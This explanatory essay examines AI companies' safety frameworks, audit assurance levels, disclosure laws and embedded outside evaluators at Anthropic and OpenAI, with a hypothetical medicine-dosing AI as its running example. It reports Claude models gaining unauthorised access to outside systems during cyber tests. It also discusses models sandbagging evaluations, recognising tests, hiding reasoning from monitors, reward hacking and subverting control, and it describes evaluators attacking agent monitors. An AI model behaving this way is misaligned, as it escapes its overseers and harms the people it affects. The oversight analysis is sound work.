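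Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify dangerous abilities in their models and respond to them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A second survey, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

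They concede that young companies might well score badly against industries with decades of practice. Their group, SaferAI, also helped write the standard on which the criteria are based. Their comparison of companies with one another is harder to dismiss. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The dosing promise, with its figure of one in a million, is more precise than most of them. Under many of the frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and under several, it judges risk relative to competitors. If every company allows itself to be as risky as the others, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a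 promise.

The study graded documents, so a careless company with a well-drafted framework might score higher than a careful company with a vague one. Some frameworks have improved since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a more detailed framework but still recommends that it make its thresholds measurable.

Disclosure is of limited use if companies don't respond to the faults outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of advanced AI models, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own published frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk. It found no public record of a specific and proportionate response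 by the company to 154 of the 179 (86%).

Companies may have fixed some of the other 86% of the problems, because a fix counted only if the company announced it specifically, as with a new safeguard, and credited the finding that prompted it. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, they dealt with 57% of the significant findings overall. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. Such claims may be true, but a ministry can't take account of a fix it doesn't know about. If an evaluator had reported that the dosing AI confused two units, the ministry would need to know whether the version it was buying still did.

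Governments did not do much better. The Belfer Center documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action for only one.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside audit could fill some of these gaps, but a three-week test and a three-year inspection can both be called an "audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

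| Level | Time | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internal workings, safety cases, incident records and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
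| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Very skilled deception and faults unknown to the whole industry |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, if the methods work |

At AAL-1, the auditors largely rely on the company's statements about what they cannot test. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, which could expose a developer that reported only its best results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

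In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable, since evaluators had run early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if the industry agreed on common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they called both dates uncertain. A ministry that wanted an audit today could therefore count on AAL-1 but would have to negotiate for AAL-2. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

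Some of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a supplement to companies' internal ones, to use "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when an outsider would help. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an audit if they find something worrying.

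A higher level makes the auditors more certain of their conclusion, which may be that the safeguards are poor. It doesn't make the system safer or the underlying tests larger. Suppose the developer of the dosing AI had followed 100,000 patients for a year and found no harm. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that the developer had done this and hidden nothing. By the rule of three, the record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 30 in a million per patient.

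### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The trust question was about leaders, not safety claims, and someone who distrusts a chief executive might still believe a test result that an outsider had checked.

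Three sets of rules now require some disclosure from developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first in the United States, followed by New York's RAISE Act. The third is the European Union's AI Act, which has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
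|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | The safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The safety framework | Summaries, where the risks call for them |
| What officials see | Summaries of the risks from models in use inside the company | Incident reports and information for a new state office | The full framework and a report on each model |
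| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires more public disclosure than the EU, which instead gives officials more access. Under California's rules, a company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to explain the redactions. The EU's AI Office can read details that a company would never publish, while a health ministry outside the EU would see only a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single public document intended to meet both sets of requirements. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally, where the danger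 is that a model might get around human oversight.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and then lets the government check. The checking is less developed than the disclosure, and the report says California still needs to become better at evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Even so, SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

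SB 53 requires companies to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The European code does expect an outside evaluation, with exceptions. It also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not saying what this means in practice. A company could therefore offer something close to AAL-1 and call it appropriate. The paper also reports that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

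Under SB 53, California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. That gives force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also rewards companies for promising little, because a promise that a company "may consider" pausing training is much harder to break than a promise that it "will pause". Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation is still unclear. The fine is also small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that. In Europe, a company with €500 million in turnover could face a fine of €15 million, or 3%.

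None of this would help the dosing scheme much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only harm that arises in certain ways, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An ordinary unit error that killed 1,000 patients would almost certainly fall outside the definition. The European rules are broader, because they count risks to public health and treat a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident. A ministry would still have to rely mainly on medical regulation and the terms of its contract.

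The American laws also cover models mostly based on how much computation went into training them. As training methods improve, a capable model may need less computation and escape the rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asks Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do, and promises to support state laws until Congress passes them. Such rules would fit the danger better but would be harder to apply, because somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the rules cover it, and a model might deliberately do worse on the test.

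### Proposals for national rules

Congress has several plans to choose from, and AI companies wrote or promoted some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

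In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an earlier, milder bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence and that the draft would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

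The word "imminent" would make that power nearly useless against a rare shared fault. If a dosing system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of harming 50 million people, no court could call the harm imminent, although the system would harm an average of 50 people a year. A rocket-launch regulator can refuse a licence because of a much smaller expected loss.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The suspicion is reasonable whenever a market leader asks for regulation, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Much depends on whom they cover, and a law that copied California's revenue threshold would exempt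 most small rivals.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it weaker than it would otherwise be. This describes the leaked draft better than Amodei's plan, because the draft would have replaced some existing state rules and left the government with little power to stop a release. Stricter rules would satisfy the safety advocates but strengthen Sacks's complaint.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. A government agency supervises the Authority, which writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them.

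An AI version could hire specialists faster than most governments and update its tests as models changed. But it would depend on the companies it judged unless someone else paid for it and chose the testers, as the researchers did for the auditors in Gujarat. If membership were voluntary, an AI company could also leave and keep selling its models, whereas a stockbroker that is expelled can't do business with the public.

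It may be easier to agree on a more modest project, such as the Appia Foundation's plan to turn international standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI, which helped to found Appia, already asks assessors in its advice on evaluations to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked the results. If every report on a dosing AI included those details, the ministry could at least tell whether two evaluators had tested the same thing.

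## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Readers of a developer's test report rely on the developer to include everything important. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, might find what the report left out. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host such evaluators in the second half of 2026. Most of the work concerns whether models act against their developers' wishes and how much AI is speeding up AI research, so a health ministry would learn little from it about medicine doses. But a ministry that sent its own experts to the supplier of a dosing AI would have to settle the same terms, including what the experts could see, who would pay them and who could remove material from their report.

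### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final version, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies use new models internally long before release, and a model with the wrong aims could do serious damage then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a further problem. Apollo argues that nobody testing a final version could have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

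Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still seems right about internal use, because testing a released model can't show what an earlier version did inside the company. The argument matters more for an AI that sets each dose individually than for a printed table of doses. For instance, if training had rewarded such an AI for keeping recorded harms low, it might have learned to favor doses whose harms nobody records.

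Preparing for outside scrutiny can also expose problems before the evaluators start work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but had missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have discovered the gap anyway, but a company that has to hand over a complete set of records has a good reason to check that nothing is missing.

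### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's claims about its models between October 2025 and November 2026. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they do give it free use of their models.

| Published | What METR examined | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the published text | What readers still take on trust |
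|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials | Cut passages from its own report, and asked METR to comment on the cuts | That the missing passages don't weaken the argument |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | An unredacted report and other materials | Cut passages from its own report | That the missing passages don't weaken the argument |
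| May 2026 | Claim that Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research | The report and some non-public materials | Left much of the underlying evidence out of its report | Internal tests and a staff survey |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Could edit METR's summary, which METR then approved | Scores and answers that Anthropic supplied |
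| 20 October 2026 | Claim that the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither | That the internal report was accurate and complete |
| 5 November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and whether the resulting risk was low | 11 weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR's reading of the hidden evidence |

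METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model, acting on its own, might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to Anthropic's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, METR could request information directly from many parts of the company, and it disagreed on some details but accepted that the risk was very low. An internal Anthropic team also reviewed the risk report and reached a similar conclusion. METR cautioned that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

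Anthropic (2025) said it cut text from the public version because some passages could have helped people misuse AI and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The first reason is easy to accept. The second required the company to weigh its own commercial interests against the public's, so it was useful to have METR comment on the cuts.

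That check covers only passages that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to consider, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A dosing AI's supplier could similarly publish its safety case without redactions and still withhold the patient data.

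In March, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, concludes that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR also published its review of the earlier version and an appendix on the differences. These are useful because the later version alone wouldn't show readers what the first one got wrong.

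METR (2026) was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, partly because of a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would shift the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points. The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it.

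Given only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but rather misleading. If a ministry accepted a dosing scheme on the same basis, part of the evidence for the scheme's safety would come from the first patients to use it.

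The September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 took place before release, and METR (2026) describes it as preliminary. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. METR's approval gives the summary some credibility, but readers can't tell which words were Anthropic's.

### A veto that nobody used

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the company's internal report and call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or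 stopped its publication, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

So readers got all of METR's conclusions, but METR had few ways to check Anthropic's facts. Anthropic didn't use its veto, but the veto is still a concern because evaluators who know a company can suppress their work may write more gently, and outsiders can't measure that effect.

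A veto does the most damage when the public doesn't know that a review is under way. Suppose evaluators criticise 60% of unsafe dosing schemes and 10% of safe ones. A safe scheme is then 2.25 times as likely as an unsafe one to get a favourable review. But suppose a supplier quietly invites three evaluators, vetoes any critical reviews and publishes a favourable one. If the evaluators reach their views independently, the supplier will have a favourable review to publish for 99.9% of safe schemes and 78% of unsafe ones. A safe scheme is then only about 1.3 times as likely as an unsafe one to have a favourable review published, so the review is very weak evidence of safety. The ministry could prevent this by requiring suppliers to announce every review before it starts, so that the ministry would notice if a review never appeared.

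### The November assessment

METR had far better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October. METR studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. It took no money but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

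METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave people less and less time to notice problems. Most of the team concluded that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which are tasks with easily graded results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

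Readers can inspect part of that estimate. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

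The cause of the acceleration is harder to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. By that estimate, if the rate doubled with AI, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR gave those polls very little weight, which seems right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

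Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

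Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

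An AI company could reduce that reliance by showing the full evidence to a second group, such as a government institute, and letting it publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would reveal no more secrets to competitors. Everyone else would still have to trust people who had seen evidence they couldn't discuss, but they would be relying on two groups instead of one.

METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself. However, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

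METR knew much more than it had in October, but its readers could check much less of what it knew. Neither arrangement is clearly better. A ministry whose own pharmacists could follow the argument might prefer the October terms, because it would see the whole argument. A ministry without such experts would have to trust someone, so it would do better with an evaluator who had seen the company's records.

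### The early warning threshold

On the same day in November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed that section of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

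In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR could compare this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

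The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate. But the statement left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. Suppose a supplier privately estimated that its dosing scheme caused 0.98 serious harms per million patients a year, and thought the true figure could be from 0.5 to 2. It could truthfully announce that the scheme was below the limit of one, but a ministry that saw the range would start looking for ways to reduce the risk.

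METR found this because it had read both versions, and no amount of testing the released models would have revealed it. The episode is also some evidence that METR is willing to contradict its host in public, although investors may not have minded learning, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was progressing faster than it had admitted.

METR's repeated agreement that the risk was low is harder to evaluate. METR may have been right each time, but there is no large set of past risk reports with known outcomes to check its accuracy against. A few months without a catastrophe would also be likely even if the risk were several times higher than METR thought.

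METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests a better way to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one assessment of the AI agents they used internally, over the same four weeks. When evaluators ask every company the same questions at the same time, no company can pick the month or topic that suits it best. METR also published a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A ministry choosing between several dosing AIs could copy both features.

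### OpenAI's four assessors

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that OpenAI would host four organisations. They include Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit for readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Can't freely publish what employees say |
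| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
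| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most precisely defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

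These claims depend on one another, and the last matters most. Suppose Apollo searched ten million internal sessions and found no attempts at subversion. If its search would recognise 90% of attempts, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in three million sessions. If it would recognise only 1%, because models had learned to keep such reasoning out of their written notes, the same result would only put the rate below about one in 33,000. Apollo could measure its recognition rate by planting attempts, as in the audit experiments, but real attempts might be better hidden. Similarly, a failure to provoke subversion is weak evidence unless the evaluators tried hard to provoke it.

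Apollo plans two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims, and will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't tell the public about the monitor. The rule has a good purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, but it also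 gives OpenAI a good deal of control over facts that staff know but that are mainly unrecorded.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can read the models' unedited written reasoning, which ordinary users don't see, and a large number of records from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more as they work, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

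The most awkward restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one of them. Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests largely on the danger from such models, so outsiders won't see some of the evidence they most lack. OpenAI may also ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted elsewhere in the report.

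The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. This is a safeguard against a manager who wants to hide bad news, because people with authority over the company will see what the public cannot. It doesn't help anyone who doubts that the committee would act. For a dosing AI, the equivalent would be to send the full report to the medicines regulator, which isn't part of the supplier.

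Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so its findings are unlikely before mid-January 2027. It plans to follow up with a broader assessment early that year, but the two sides have not settled the details.

### Employee-level access

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar commitment. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

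In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

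That last condition looks more damaging than the lack of Slack access. Evaluators would want to hear from employees with serious worries, but those employees are unlikely to come forward if their employer must be told first. Former colleagues already describe OpenAI's safety staff as afraid to speak. Slack access would be useful, but companies have ordinary reasons to refuse it, since Slack contains a great deal of private and irrelevant material.

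OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. The pilot goes well beyond questioning a finished model. It has some features of the second AI Assurance Level, such as access to safety cases and internal records.

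Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and its choice of assessors, and notes that it was voluntary, but thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. OpenAI could reasonably start small, but it would be easier to believe the pilot was a first step if the company had said when and how it would provide employee-level access.

OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) briefly describes the accord as a pledge by its signatories to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilot satisfies the accord. If so, a company can keep the pledge without giving evaluators anything like the access its own staff have. "Partner" could cover a three-week test or a permanent office, and it leaves open whether the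 auditor reports to the company or to the public, which makes a big difference.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that it calls "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Full employee access would not remove this limit, since employees can't normally publish what they learn at work either. The public benefits from evaluators' access only if the evaluators are free to report what they learn.

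### Independence, expertise and the shortage of evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. METR's reliance on donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, much like the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat. Two other parts of the Gujarat reform are missing, because AI companies still choose their evaluators and nobody regularly repeats a sample of the evaluators' work.

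An unpaid evaluator still depends on companies for access. METR could not have written its November assessment without Anthropic's cooperation, and a group known for harsh findings might have more trouble getting access to the next company. METR's frank reviews suggest that this pressure has not silenced it. The pressure could be stronger on a newer group with no other projects. A rule requiring companies to admit some qualified evaluator would reduce the pressure.

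Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Work of this kind may well make models safer, but it shouldn't be counted as independent verification. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which will matter more if companies keep trying to buy the firms that assess them.

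Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has been in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but her argument hardly depends on that. For the dosing scheme, the ministry would need people who understood how the AI had learned and people who understood the drug. An AI specialist might confirm that the training data had no duplicates without noticing that it contained almost no pregnant women. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

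Few organisations can do this work, so companies often share an evaluator. METR, for example, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This lets it compare companies, but any blind spot in its methods would affect every review. Relying on one evaluator also creates a security risk, because an attacker could get several companies' secrets from one place. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

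Money seems to be less of a constraint than finding enough suitable people and getting companies to accept them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If a skilled evaluator cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for 142 person-years of work, more than 250 times what METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic, although METR has many other uses for the money.

Even very small outside teams have found vulnerabilities that AI companies missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and discovered several new ones. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several. These results don't show how many vulnerabilities remained undiscovered.

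A second team could help estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams examine the dosing system independently. One finds ten faults and the other eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight faults are also about 40% of the total, there are about 20 altogether. The teams have found 14 different ones, which leaves about six. The true number would be higher if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and teams with the same training would tend to miss the same ones. The method therefore works best with evaluators from different backgrounds, who are the hardest to find while so few groups do this work.
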